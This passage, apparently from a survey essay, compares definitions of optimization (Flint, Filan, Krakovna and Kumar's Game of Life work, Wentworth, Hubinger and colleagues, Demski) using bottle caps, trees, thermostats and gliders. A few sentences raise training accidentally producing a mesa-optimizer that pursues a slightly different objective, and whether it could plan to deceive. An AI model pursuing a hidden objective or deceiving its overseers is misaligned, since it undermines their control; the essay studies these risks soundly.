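Even the capped bottle converges to a state in which the water is settled at the bottom. The water returns there after someone shakes the bottle, just as billiard balls come to rest on a table. Flint's reasons show only that "water inside the bottle" is not a suitable target.

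Flint could accept both results, as he accepts the ball. Filan asks whether the cap is an optimizer, while Flint asks whether the bottle, cap and water together are an optimizing system. Someone can say that water, funnel, bottle and gravity together optimize weakly without calling the funnel an optimizer. But then Flint has not explained what is wrong with calling a rigid object an optimizer. He has excluded one rigid object because it doesn't make anything converge, and has declined to ask whether the others are optimizers.

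Another commenter on Filan's post imagines a superintelligent bottle cap, equipped with manufacturing arms and dedicated to staying on its bottle. An ordinary cap stays on in a narrow range of circumstances. The superintelligent cap also stays on in many others, including when people try to remove it. The commenter concludes that a genuine optimizer achieves its result in a much larger set of environments. This criterion fits the difference between the ball alone and the ball with a robot, but like Flint's continuous range, it sets no minimum number of environments for optimization.

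### Whose goal the tree serves

The remaining objection is that a goal is involved, but it belongs to something outside the tree. A bottle cap keeps water in because a manufacturer wanted it to, and a tree grows tall because natural selection favoured tall trees.

One commenter objected to Filan's examples and suggested using the comparison with absence to identify things "downstream from an optimizer" instead of optimizers themselves. The cap would then be downstream from someone who wanted to keep water in bottles. The reply was that this covers too much. Without the Earth's crust there would be far fewer Holiday Inns, but the crust is not downstream from anyone who wanted more of them. The commenter then added the condition that the optimizer must have helped to cause the thing, which excludes the crust, but expected to need further conditions.

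For the tree, Flint replies that the system under study is one tree growing from a seed. When a robot pushes a ball, he can point to the robot as the part of the system that moves the ball. Natural selection is not a part of the tree's system in this way. It may explain how the seed came to exist, but it does not drive the seed's growth.

He also considers whether the tree's DNA might be the optimizer. DNA stays the same throughout the tree's life, and tiny changes to it can disable the tree, as tiny changes to a robot's code can disable the robot. But each cell has its own copy, so altering a few copies makes little difference. The DNA also has no effect without the cell's machinery for making proteins and the tree's means of collecting water, nutrients and energy.

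These replies explain what makes the tree grow, but not why it grows towards this target instead of another. The absence of an agent from the box does not settle that, because an agent outside the box could have set the target. The builders in the sealed chamber, for example, work towards a target set by the architect who drew the blueprint, even though the architect is not in the chamber.

Flint's definition also cannot pick out one target from several that a tree reaches together. As a tree grows, it tends towards its full size, but also towards arrangements in which the ground beneath it is in shade. Those arrangements are also rare, and the tree also returns to them after someone cuts off a branch. A biologist can say that height is what matters and shade is often a by-product, because taller trees caught more light and left more seeds. That explanation depends on the history of the species.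 Flint's conditions involve only the states and the rule, so an atom-for-atom identical tree that formed by chance would get the same description.

A system's history can therefore explain why it has a particular target, but that history need not contain an agent. The targets of the cap, the funnel and the square-root program trace back to a person. The tree's target traces back to natural selection, which Yudkowsky calls an accidental process that "basically just started happening one day", and an ordinary valley's to erosion. Someone who insists on an agent at the start would have to put one behind evolution, as William Paley did when he argued that a watch found in a desert implies a watchmaker. Yudkowsky thinks Paley was right to look for an optimization process behind living things and was wrong only about what kind of process it was.

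This makes evolution a better example than the tree for this argument. A critic can attribute the tree's target to evolution, but there was no earlier selection process or designer to account for evolution's target.

Flint also considers the objection that a tree can't "really" optimize if it doesn't intend to reach its target. He answers that people expect a central mind with central intentions because they believe they have one, but that most optimizing systems have no central mind and human minds are less centralized than people think. His claim about most optimizing systems assumes his own definition, since someone who requires intention would not count those systems as optimizing. His claim about human minds may even count against him, because if humans are agents without a central mind, a tree's lack of one doesn't show that it isn't an agent. To show that nothing in the tree intends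 the result, he would need an account of intention that applies to humans and not to trees, and he doesn't address that question.

The case that evolution optimizes without a goal-directed agent is firmer, because the retina and the starving elephants are evidence that the process does not look ahead. Selection keeps whatever leaves more copies now, so it cannot go through a temporary loss to reach a later gain. On most accounts, acting because of a future result requires at least the ability to do that.

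### Whether the conclusion follows from the definition

If "optimize" means to converge robustly on a small target set, then optimization needs no agent almost by definition, and a valley would serve as an example as well as a tree. Someone who defines optimizing as making things better by an agent's own standards can reach the opposite conclusion just as easily. Flint acknowledges that he is working within his own definition, so his argument can't persuade someone who rejects that definition.

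However, the claims about trees and evolution do not depend on the word "optimization". Processes without foresight can reliably produce extremely rare arrangements of matter and restore them after damage. This is an empirical fact, and before Darwin many people reasonably believed it was false. A critic who reserves "optimization" for agents still has to accept this fact and find another name for it.

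The choice between definitions then depends on what people want to do with them. Flint wants to say what a square-root program and a team of builders have in common, and a definition that required an agent would leave out the program. Dovetail wants to describe agents as a special kind of optimizer, which would be circular if the definition of optimization already mentioned agents.

Filan has a more practical aim: he wants to detect from an algorithm, without running it, whether it optimizes. Someone who trains a neural network to control something might unknowingly produce a network that itself optimizes, and for a slightly different measure of success than the one used in training. Filan rejects any definition based on surprise, because someone with the source code can calculate exactly what the algorithm will do. He wants a definition that refers to the algorithm's internal workings. For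 example, he recognizes gradient ascent as optimization because each step improves the result a little. In a later review of his post, he wrote that he knew of no definition that met this need.

Flint's definition meets it only in part. The square-root program's formula is simple enough that one can work out the basin without running the program. But no general method can determine from a program's code whether it will ever reach a given target, because such a method would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable. The definition also does not distinguish a program that searches for the right answer from a loop that only keeps writing it.

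In a review of *The ground of optimization*, Kosoy judges Flint's definition by how well it separates dangers that need different responses. "Optimization risks" in Flint's sense would include pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection, and runaway global warming, which optimizes for higher temperatures. Neither has much in common with the risks of AI, which Kosoy traces to agents that can learn. Kosoy also asks for an example of an AI system in Flint's middle tier, one that optimizes but is not an agent, and objects that Flint's only example is a tree. The square-root program would fit the tier if it counted as AI, but few people would worry about it.

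## Robustness and retargetability in Conway's Game of Life

Flint's definition puts bacteria, trees and robots in one class, but he also proposes ways to compare them. Robustness is the variety and size of the disturbances a system can absorb while still reaching its target set. Duality is how far the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that it works on. A system is more retargetable if a smaller change can give it a different target set while leaving it equally robust. Retargetability seems especially relevant to agents, because a system whose target someone can change looks more like it has a goal than a ball in a valley does.

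### The ball and the robot

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint points out that adding a robot to get the ball past barriers to the bottom of the valley makes the system more robust but also introduces new weaknesses. Cutting one of the robot's wires or flipping one bit of its memory can disable it, whereas hardly any change that small would stop a ball without a robot from reaching the bottom.

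Disabling the robot usually does little harm, since gravity still pulls the ball down unless the robot is in the way. Reversing a sign in the robot's code is worse, because the robot then carries the ball to the highest point. The system becomes worse than the valley alone at getting the ball to the bottom, but it optimizes for the opposite target as robustly as it did for the original one.

Flint calls this retargetability. A microscopic change to a bare valley generally won't make the ball settle somewhere else. Flint places trees in between, because changing the shape of a tree's leaves would mean editing the DNA in all of its cells at once. But every tree starts as a single fertilized cell, and at that stage one edit is enough. A system's retargetability can therefore depend on when someone tries to change it.

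The halving rule becomes retargetable if we add a second number that sets its target. Let the state be a pair of numbers from 0 to 7, x and t. At each step, the rule halves the distance from x to t, rounding down, and leaves t alone. With t = 0, this is the ordinary halving rule. From any start, x reaches t within three steps, so the rule corrects any change to x. If someone changes t to 5, the rule doesn't correct that change, and every x goes to 5 instead.

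### Why use the Game of Life

Several researchers have looked for a simpler world in which to define robustness and retargetability, because it is hard to say whether moving a ball ten metres is a larger disturbance than flipping a bit. One such world is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

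These rules produce various objects. A block, a two-by-two square of live cells, never changes. Three live cells in a row form a blinker, which alternates between horizontal and vertical. A glider is a group of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Enthusiasts have built logic gates and whole computers out of such parts.

Life is a deterministic dynamical system whose rules don't distinguish an agent from its environment, since both consist of the same cells. The rules also destroy information. For example, a board with one live cell and an empty board both lead to an empty board. Convergence in Life therefore doesn't require exporting entropy to the surroundings, whereas convergence under reversible physics does.

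### Exact definitions

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, define both properties for this world.

- **Pattern:** a complete state of the grid, which says of every cell whether it is live. A pattern is finite if it has finitely many live cells.
- **Context:** a pattern c that serves as the surroundings of a finite pattern p, the possible agent.
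- **Instantiation:** placing p in c by overwriting the cells that a mask m marks, so that c(p) has the same cells as p where m is true and the same cells as c everywhere else. By default, m covers the live cells of p and all the cells that touch them.
- **Property:** a set P of patterns, which plays the role of the target set. A trajectory achieves P if it is in P at some step.
- **Robustness:** p is robust for P within a set of contexts C if, for every c in C, the trajectory that starts at c(p) achieves P.
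- **Basin of attraction:** the largest set of contexts within which p is robust for P.
- **Retargetability:** p is retargetable for a set G of properties if there is a set of contexts C such that, for every property Pᵢ in G, a small change turns p into a pattern pᵢ that is robust for Pᵢ within C.

The basin here contains surroundings, not whole states as in Flint's definition. Disturbances are also part of the surroundings. To disturb p at step 100, one includes surroundings with a glider that will hit p at that step, rather than changing the board from outside. Krakovna and Kumar think that some outside interventions probably have no equivalent of this kind. One reason is that some patterns can be set by hand but cannot arise from any earlier arrangement under Life's rule.

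The definition of robustness only requires a trajectory to enter P once, so it counts trajectories that just pass through. The same problem arose with the rotation rule, which visits every number. Krakovna and Kumar therefore consider only stable properties, which a trajectory cannot leave once it enters. Any property can be made stable by adding all the states that its members lead to. Under the rotation rule, 5 leads to every other number, so stabilizing the target 5 expands it to the whole state space, and the rule no longer seems to aim at anything.

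A pattern seems more like an optimizer the larger C is and the smaller P is, but Krakovna and Kumar found no clearly correct way to measure the size of either set. They consider counting the patterns in a set, averaging the number of live cells per pattern, and Kolmogorov complexity. Counting is of limited use on an infinite board because a single glider approaching from different distances gives infinitely many contexts.

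### Blocks, gliders and eaters

Krakovna and Kumar match four of Flint's examples with objects in Life. An eater is a small stable pattern that can destroy a glider and return to its original shape.

| Flint's example | Object in Life | Optimizing system? | Status of the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped bottle | Block | No | exists |
| Satellite in orbit | Glider | No | exists |
| Ball in a valley | Eater | Yes | exists, but eats gliders only in certain positions |
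| Ball with a robot | Mobile eater, which would seek out other patterns and consume them | Yes | hypothetical |

The block does little besides stay in place, and it is easy to disrupt. On an otherwise empty board, one extra live cell in line with one of the block's rows, with one dead cell between them, turns the block into a beehive, a stable ring of six live cells, in two steps. A deflected glider doesn't return to its old path, just as a satellite doesn't return to its old orbit after a push.

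The eater and the block differ in how many outcomes they allow. Krakovna and Kumar compare them by finding the smallest property each pattern achieves across a set of contexts. If the contexts are other stable patterns that do not overlap with the block, the block and its neighbour both stay as they are, so there are as many outcomes as contexts. If the contexts are gliders heading for an eater, the only outcome is a board containing just the eater.

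Even the eater is not very robust. Krakovna and Kumar first wrote that it withstands any spaceship (a pattern that moves) heading towards it. They narrowed the claim to gliders after a commenter pointed out that an eater works only for gliders on a particular diagonal. A larger version that Dave Buckingham found in the 1970s can eat gliders on four adjacent diagonals, according to *eater2*, a page on a Life reference site, but it takes longer to recover after each one.

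Another commenter on *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* says that changing a pattern in Life usually makes it break up into scattered debris. At the time, it was an open problem whether any pattern (presumably other than an empty board) could recover from a change to any single cell. The commenter's most promising idea for a robust pattern was a colony of self-copying machines that clear the space around them and replace destroyed members.

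Sensing danger in advance is also difficult in Life. Nothing can spread through empty space faster than one cell every two steps, counting along rows and columns. Gliders already move at that speed, so no signal can overtake one through empty space to warn that it is coming. A robot in a valley, by contrast, can see a barrier before the ball reaches it.

### Guns and computers

One of Krakovna and Kumar's two examples of retargetability is a glider gun, a pattern that emits a stream of gliders. If each possible target is a glider in a different quarter of the board, rotating the gun switches between targets. The rotation is a small change when measured by the length of its description, but it alters many cells.

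The other example is a Turing machine, a simple general model of a computer, built from Life cells. Suppose it computes a function f. For each input x, the target is the set of boards on which the machine's output tape contains f(x). Writing a new x on the input tape changes the target, and this is a small change on every measure they consider.

Both examples assume that the surroundings contain only stable patterns that don't overlap with the machinery or, in the gun's case, its lines of fire. Krakovna and Kumar suspect that robustness and retargetability conflict, because a stray glider that altered the Turing machine's input would also alter its target. In the halving rule with a dial, the conflict is unavoidable if disturbances can change t, because the rule cannot then be both robust for t = 0 and retargetable to t = 5. If disturbances change only x, the rule is perfectly robust and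 perfectly retargetable. Engineers can therefore ease the conflict by shielding the dial from ordinary disturbances, as a robot's casing shields its memory.

### The empty board

Krakovna and Kumar originally also counted "death" in Life as an optimizing system, by analogy with rising entropy. A commenter objected that neither death nor high entropy is a small target, because there are too many ways to be dead and, by definition, too many ways to have high entropy. The states with each property therefore make up much of its basin. Flint had made the same point about the universe as a whole.

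They replied that they had meant a single target state, the empty board, with a basin of boards on which no group has more than three live cells. That basin is slightly too large, because three cells in a row survive as a blinker and three in an L become a block. But isolated cells and pairs vanish in one step, so many boards lead to the empty one.

This defence would make every finite pattern an optimizing system, not just the empty board. Lone cells vanish just as quickly on a board that also contains a block, a glider or a computer, provided they are far enough from it. Krakovna and Kumar accepted this argument, called the result uninteresting and corrected the post.

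The correction removes that example, but another raises the same difficulty. Suppose the pattern is a block, the target is the board with only that block, and the contexts are all boards with one distant live cell. The block is robust for this single target across infinitely many contexts, so the "no" in the table does not follow from the definitions. It depends on a judgement that distant lone cells are not a serious disturbance.

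One commenter accepted calling every finite pattern an optimizing system, and proposed separating the parts of a system that cannot affect each other. For example, two planets about to collide 20 light years away will do so whatever people on Earth are doing, so the collision and the people are separate systems. In Life, this separation would mean crediting the optimization to the empty space in which the lone cell dies instead of to the block.

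Another remedy is to run each context again without the pattern. The lone cell vanishes whether or not the block is there, while the glider vanishes only if the eater is there. Instantiation makes this comparison exact, but comparing a system with its absence also made a bottle cap count as an optimizer.

### Controlling a larger region

An eater affects only the patterns that reach it. In *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, Flint (2021) asks whether a pattern could determine the state of a region far larger than itself. He imagines someone choosing the contents of a 10²⁰ by 10²⁰ square in one corner of a 10³⁰ by 10³⁰ grid, without seeing the rest, which is random. The aim is for the whole grid to resemble a giant smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps. In Krakovna and Kumar's terms, the pattern in the corner must be robust for this target across random contexts that fill all but one part in 10²⁰ of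 the grid.

No pattern can succeed against every filling. The opposite corner might contain the same pattern rotated 180 degrees, with nothing in between. Life's rules preserve that symmetry, so the grid would stay symmetric, but a smiley face looks different upside down. Flint therefore requires success with at least 99% of fillings. He requires only a resemblance to a smiley face because the corner has far fewer possible starting patterns than the grid has final states, so most exact final states cannot be reached.

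Rival controllers are unlikely to appear by chance. By one commenter's method of estimation, a random grid of this size should contain any given pattern that fits into a square of about 14 by 14 cells, which is probably too small for any sophisticated pattern. The main obstacle is ash, the Life enthusiasts' term for the small stable and oscillating objects that a random region soon settles into. The corner pattern would have to clear them away before it could draw anything.

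The evidence on whether this is possible is mixed:

- In *Life inside the game of life*, a discussion on the ConwayLife forum, one participant fired single gliders into random debris at intervals of 200 steps. About 20 gliders were enough, on average, to lengthen a narrow path by one cell, and some paths in these experiments reached 10,000 cells. A method for widening the path seemed to work at first but failed in further tests. The participant described the experiments as ad hoc and did no statistical analysis.
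- A commenter on *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* fired gliders along 20 adjacent lanes. The collisions created more ash than they destroyed, and it grew back towards the source.
- Dave Greene, who co-wrote a book on Life, reported on new experiments from October 2021. He thought that a reliable way of clearing ash looked much more likely than a year earlier, though nobody had fully proved that it would work.
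- *Construction Challenges and Ideas*, another ConwayLife discussion, mentions that a member was still looking for groups of spaceships that clear ash in the summer of 2026.

A clearing method does not have to work every time. Another participant in the forum discussion noted that if a self-copying machine succeeds more often than it fails, the number of machines still grows on average. But one of Flint's commenters strongly expects that no starting pattern in Life could withstand random surroundings. Flint's question remains open.

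Flint also proposes the "AI hypothesis", that any pattern able to control a region much larger than itself does so by perception, thought and action "that are recognizably AI-like". An exploding star affects a huge region too, so he requires that the pattern be able to arrange matter into any simple shape, which takes retargetability as well as robustness.

Several commenters doubted the hypothesis. They argued that a designer could work out a clearing routine beforehand and build it into the pattern, because Life's rules are known and random ash is much the same everywhere. The design might take great intelligence, but the pattern would only carry out instructions. Flint replied that trees and bacteria also start small and reshape their surroundings, and that he sees no fundamental difference between them and future AI systems. This makes the hypothesis easier to defend, mainly because it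 broadens "AI-like" to include things that most people would not call intelligent.

### Does retargetability mark an agent?

Flint writes in *The ground of optimization* that changes of target "may point to a concept with some similarity to that of an agent". Someone who can change the target can choose one that suits their own goals.

A thermostat with a dial keeps a room at 18 degrees on cold nights and after someone opens a window. If its owner turns the dial to 21, it maintains the new temperature just as well. A digital thermostat stores the setting in a few bits of memory, so the change is as small as the one that redirects the robot. If high retargetability is enough to make something an agent, the thermostat is an agent, and so is the halving rule with a dial.

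Krakovna and Kumar count a system as more retargetable if it has more possible targets, or more interesting ones. By this measure, a thermostat could count as less retargetable because its range of targets is narrow, but a programmable machine would count as more retargetable than almost anything else. A Turing machine that squares numbers has a different target for every input, yet few people would say that it wants to output 144 when someone enters 12.

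The Turing machine in Life is fragile, so perhaps an agent must be robust as well as have a wide choice of targets. This requirement rules out the machine, but not a loop that keeps restoring a variable to a stored number. A user can edit the stored number to any value the computer can hold, so the loop also has a wide choice of targets.

Agents probably do not have to be retargetable either. Two robots could move balls to the bottom of valleys with equal skill, and respond to every barrier in the same way, even if one stored its goal in a single memory cell and the other had its goal built into circuits throughout its body. Only the first would be highly retargetable, because changing the second robot's goal would mean rebuilding it. If the second robot also resisted being rebuilt, it would be even harder to retarget, yet most people would take the resistance as a sign that it was more of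 an agent.

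## Which part of a system does the optimizing

In both systems, the robot is clearly the part that does the optimizing, wherever it stores its goal. Such a system has high duality, meaning that it divides clearly into an engine of optimization, here the robot, and an object being optimized, here the ball. The standard example in *The ground of optimization* is a robot moving a vase, which Flint contrasts with a tree, where he finds no such division.

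Flint gives no formula for duality, but he says that a highly dualistic system may recover from disturbances to the object but not from disturbances to the engine. For example, the robot fetches the vase if someone moves it, but the vase cannot repair a cut wire in the robot. The halving rule with a dial similarly corrects changes to x but not to the target t. If we used this pattern as a test for the engine, however, t would count as the engine even though it only stores a number, and so would anything the system needs and cannot replace, such as the robot's battery.

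### The liver and the bank balance

Filan needs his liver to earn money. He writes in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* that, given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to imagine anything his liver could do that would make him much richer. The liver is therefore close to ideal for his bank balance without seeming to optimize it.

Flint replies that the optimizing system is the person together with the whole economy. From any state in which the person is healthy and wants money, this system tends towards a high bank balance despite many obstacles. A bank balance has no upper limit, as Flint notes, so his definition needs some threshold to mark off a target set. The liver is necessary to the system, but Flint thinks there is no answer to whether it is the part doing the optimizing. He compares this to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting, or whether the fuel pump is a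 car's true "engine of locomotion".

The question of which body orbits the other has an answer, but it is a matter of degree. Two bodies circle their common centre of mass. If a planet of mass m is at a distance a from a star of mass M, the star is am/(M + m) from that centre. For the Earth and the Sun this is about 450 kilometres, compared with the Sun's radius of 696,000 kilometres, so the Earth does nearly all the moving. Pluto's moon Charon has about an eighth of Pluto's mass, and both circle a point in the empty space between them. Neither body alone is responsible for the orbit, since each pulls on the other with equal force. But a robot and a vase have no such symmetry, so the comparison with orbits does not show that it is meaningless to ask which of them does the optimizing.

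The fuel pump is more like the liver. Replacing the pump doesn't change where the car goes, but replacing the driver may. Similarly, a person pursuing money would still pursue it after a liver transplant, whereas a change to the brain could make them pursue fame instead. This is a reason to credit the brain, and not the liver, with the optimizing. But the same reasoning would then credit whichever cells store the goal over the rest of the brain, just as it picks out t in the halving rule. Flint warns against this last step, because a robot's memory cells do nothing without the rest of the robot.

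### Holding one part fixed

A measure from 2022 asks how much a part's response reduces the effect of a disturbance. It starts with a network of causes, selects a part A, and slightly changes an earlier quantity p. It then compares the effect on a later quantity f in two cases. In one, A responds to the change as it normally would. In the other, A does exactly what it would have done without the change. The measure is

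Op(A; p, f) = −log₂ |(df/dp with A responding) / (df/dp with A fixed)|.

Each bit means A's response halves the effect of the disturbance. A negative score means A amplifies it. If A does not depend on p, the two derivatives are equal and the score is zero.

The first worked example is a simple thermostat. With R for the room's temperature and T for the thermostat's reading, the rules are

T_t = R_{t−1} − d
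R_t = R_{t−1} − kT_{t−1},

where d is the desired temperature and k the strength of the heating and cooling. The thermostat records how far the room was from the desired temperature one step earlier, and the room's temperature then changes by k times the recorded difference. Let d be 25 degrees and k be 0.01, and let the room start at 35 degrees with a reading of 10. Now suppose that someone makes the room 0.001 degrees warmer at the start.

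| Steps | Extra warmth, thermostat responding | Extra warmth, thermostat fixed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 bits |
| 100 | 0.000366 | 0.001 | 1.45 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.00000004 | 0.001 | 14.6 bits |

Doubling k roughly doubles the score after 1,000 steps, to 29.7 bits. The score stays the same if the outside temperature rises and falls during the run, because these changes affect every case equally and cancel out. Changing d makes no difference either, so the score can't be used to tell which temperature the thermostat is set to.

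The thermostat can respond only because the room's temperature varies. In *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, Weinberger (2025) argues that typical feedback mechanisms do not keep a variable constant, although engineers and biologists often describe control that way. Weinberger also distinguishes controlling a variable from intervening on it. If someone fixed the room at 25 degrees from outside, the disturbance would never reach the thermostat, and there would be no response to measure.

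The measure handles the bottle cap better than comparing the system with and without the cap does. A rigid cap hardly changes when the water moves, so holding it fixed makes almost no difference, and its score is about zero. The liver's score depends on the disturbance. If p is the amount of alcohol in the blood, the liver responds and protects the person's later earnings, so it gets a positive score for the bank balance. If p is the loss of a customer, the liver behaves as before while the brain looks for another customer. One commenter on Filan's post similarly pointed out that the liver senses the blood but not the bank account.

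However, the measure does not determine how to divide a system into parts. The thermostat's equations also describe a ball moving through thick syrup to the bottom of a smooth bowl, if R is the ball's position, d the position of the bottom and −kT the ball's velocity. If the velocity did not respond to the position, a ball that started slightly further away would stay that much further away. Because it does respond, the difference shrinks, and the ball's velocity scores 14.6 bits for "optimizing" the ball's position. One can exclude this case by adding a rule to the measure that only separate physical objects count as parts. The bowl then scores zero because it does not respond to the ball.

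The formula also considers only very small disturbances. A heater at full power cannot respond to a slightly colder room, so it scores zero even though it is heating the room. But ignoring large disturbances helps when a system has a backup, such as the champion in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* who would take over Filan's game of Go if he played badly. If a spare thermostat turns on only when the room is five degrees off, a tiny disturbance to a settled room does not trigger it, and the main thermostat keeps its full score. A test that removed the main thermostat would trigger the spare, making the main one look unnecessary.

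### Optimization at a distance

Any object trivially optimizes something if its own behaviour can be the target. A rock, for example, would count as optimizing for whatever it does. To avoid this, *Optimization at a Distance* (Wentworth, 2022) considers only systems that steer something far from themselves. Distance here means the number of intermediate layers in a network of causes. If someone plans a party for next week, each layer can be the state of the world at one moment between now and the party.

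Most small interactions have no lasting effect across many layers. Air molecules bump into the planner's hair, but this hardly affects the party except through broad quantities such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth's Telephone Theorem implies that distant parts of a network interact only through information that the layers between them preserve almost perfectly. He proposes to define an agent's actions and observations as this information, rather than as everything that crosses the surface of its body. The exact boundary then matters less. One can draw it around a driver or around the driver and the car, since the same information about the route crosses both.

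A distance requirement does not exclude the liver, because its effects pass through many layers before they reach the bank balance. Another commenter on Filan's post would call the liver a health optimizer instead, since it affects the balance only by affecting the person's health. But if the nearer effect were always preferred, every object, like the rock, would count as optimizing its own immediate physical effects. The commenter suggests balancing this preference with a penalty for complicated descriptions, and accepts that the result would vary between observers. "Health" is the simplest description for most people, but a medical scientist can describe what the liver does to the blood almost as simply.

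One reader of Wentworth's post raised another difficult case, a laser beam that carries the text of the Bible into space. The beam preserves much information over a long distance but may never hit anything, so it is hard to say what it steers besides itself. Another reader imagined a person who presses buttons according to the internal state of a rock, and asked whether the boundary should include the rock. Wentworth answered that he was only laying groundwork and stating necessary conditions. He added that the optimization must also withstand changes in the environment, which rules out the rock.

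### How much influence can reach a distant target

Wentworth then proved a limit on optimization at a distance. Let M₀ be the optimizer's direct outputs and M₁, M₂ and so on the layers between it and its target. P is the actual distribution over these layers, and Q is a reference distribution, such as the one that random outputs would produce. Then

D(P(Mᵢ₊₁)‖Q(Mᵢ₊₁)) ≤ D(P(Mᵢ)‖Q(Mᵢ)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in bits. If this divergence measures optimization, the number of bits can fall from one layer to the next but never rise.

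The theorem assumes that the outputs affect each later layer only through the layer before it, and that the probabilities of moving from one layer's state to the next are the same under P and Q. The proof uses the joint divergence of two neighbouring layers. This equals the divergence of the first layer alone, because the probabilities of moving from the first to the second are the same under both distributions. It also equals the second layer's divergence plus a term that cannot be negative, so the second layer's divergence cannot exceed the first's.

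For example, suppose someone sets x to 5, and the reference is a random number from 0 to 7. This choice amounts to 3 bits. After one step of the halving rule, x is 2 and the reference is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 3, so 2 bits remain. After two steps 1 bit remains, and after three steps none remain, because x would have reached 0 anyway. The rotation rule would preserve all 3 bits indefinitely.

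One reader of the proof applied the limit to a video game that accepts 10,000 binary inputs per second. A player can supply at most 36 million bits in an hour, so the player cannot guarantee any event that random inputs would produce with probability below 2⁻³⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. But if the player is compared with one who never presses anything, rather than with random inputs, pressing a single key counts as infinitely many bits, and the theorem sets no limit.

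A short program that starts a superintelligence on a remote server is not an exception, even though a few lines of code could transform the world. Random typing has some chance of producing the same lines, so the transformed world is at least that probable under the reference distribution. Choosing the superintelligence's goal would take more bits.

The theorem's second assumption can fail if the optimizer observes its environment. Suppose half of all days are cold, and a room is comfortable only if its heater runs on cold days and stays off on the others. One heater turns on at random half the time, and another turns on exactly when the day is cold. Their outputs have the same distribution, so the divergence between them is zero. But the second heater keeps the room comfortable every day and the first only half the time, a difference of 1 bit. The bit comes from matching the output to the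 weather, which the distribution of outputs alone does not show.

The theorem also requires the optimizer to be specified in advance, since P and Q differ only because of its outputs. Where the assumptions hold, the theorem can show that a part's outputs contain too few bits to account for a result, but it does not identify which part is responsible when several could each account for it.

### Optimizers that search

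Other definitions depend on how the part works internally. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Like Filan, they are concerned that training may produce an optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer.

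As expected, neither the bottle cap nor the liver is an optimizer under this definition, because neither searches for anything. The cap's manufacturer did optimize it to hold water in. Filan takes a similar approach in a later review of his own post, calling agency "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system".

The definition can also classify two systems differently even when they behave identically. Suppose one chess program searches for each move, while another looks up the same moves in a table that someone compiled from the first program's searches. Only the first is an optimizer under this definition. The distinction is useful because the first program can evaluate a position that is missing from the table. But a program that searched for the best move, discarded the result and played at random would also meet the definition as worded.

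### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) responds to Hubinger and colleagues by dividing optimizers into two types. A selection process can try many candidates, evaluate each and output the best. Only the final output matters, and trying one candidate does not change how good the others are. A control process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, cannot fly every path and then choose the best, and each turn affects where it can go next.

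Choosing a baseline for measuring optimization is much harder for a control process than for a selection process. A selection process has explicit candidates and scores, so one can compare its final choice with a random candidate. For a control process, one has to decide which paths it could have taken and, in many cases, what its goal is.

| Definition | Thermostat | Guided missile | Chess program |
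|---|---|---|---|
| Flint's optimizing system | yes, together with the room | yes, together with the aircraft it chases | yes, together with a weaker opponent |
| Response measure, with the part held fixed | positive score for correcting the temperature | positive score for correcting its course | no score as written, because chess moves are not continuous |
| Wentworth's distance condition | met, for the room's later temperature | met, for the later collision | met, for the result of the game |
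| Hubinger and colleagues' internal search | no | no, if it steers by a formula | yes, if it searches for moves |
| Demski's two types | control | control | control that uses selection |

Demski thinks that guided missiles probably steer by formula. Under one common formula, the missile turns in proportion to how fast the direction to its target is changing. A missile may also use a simple model of the world to track the target. Such a missile would represent its target and calculate how to reach it, but it would not be an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition unless it also ran a search.

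A chess program controls the real game, in which it cannot take back a move. To choose each move, it selects from many possibilities in its model of the game. Selection can also produce a controller, as when engineers train a neural network in a simulator to operate a robot. A sophisticated search can itself contain a controller that decides which candidate to test next, since each test uses computing time.

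Demski considers several ways to make the distinction exact, but finds exceptions to all of them:

- Selection might require perfect feedback about each candidate. But many search algorithms have only noisy feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller.
- Control might require earlier choices to affect later ones. But someone choosing between slot machines with unknown payoffs faces the same machines every time. Demski still calls this control, because every choice wins or loses real money.
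- Selection might be the case in which only the final result matters. But natural selection is a clear example of selection, and it has no final result that matters more than the generations before it.

Demski ends by considering whether selection and control are two ways of analysing a system rather than two types of system. One can treat a search algorithm as a controller by judging how its single output performs in the world, and treat a controller's decisions as a selection problem by looking for beliefs, goals and plans inside it. If so, the distinction can clarify what someone means by asking which part of a system is the optimizer, but it cannot settle the question.

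### If only whole systems optimize

One could use Flint's definition of an optimizing system to identify optimizers, by saying that a part optimizes for a target if adding it to its surroundings turns them into an optimizing system with that target. A robot passes this test, since the vase would stay where it was without it. But a liver would also count as optimizing for money if it were transplanted into someone otherwise too ill to earn any. A large black hole could pass too, since placing one in the middle of a galaxy might create a system that tends towards an even larger black hole. The test therefore has the same fault as others that compare what happens with and without a part.

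Flint prefers not to ask which part of a system does the optimizing. He accepts that the concept of an optimizer is useful for designing intelligent systems, but he does not want to treat it as basic. One drawback is that his definition does not connect what the same part does in different places. A robot and a vase in one room form one optimizing system, and the same robot with a different vase in another room forms a second. To explain why both systems work, or to predict what will happen in a third room, we have to refer to the robot itself.

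This is a bigger problem for Filan, who wants to know whether a trained controller is an optimizer before anyone uses it. At that stage its surroundings may still be unknown, so there is no complete system to assess. Of the definitions in the table, only Hubinger and colleagues' can be applied to the controller alone, and it excludes thermostats and probably guided missiles. Demski warns that a learned algorithm of this excluded kind could still push powerfully towards the wrong result, though it could not plan to deceive anyone.

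## Goal-directed systems in cybernetics and the philosophy of science

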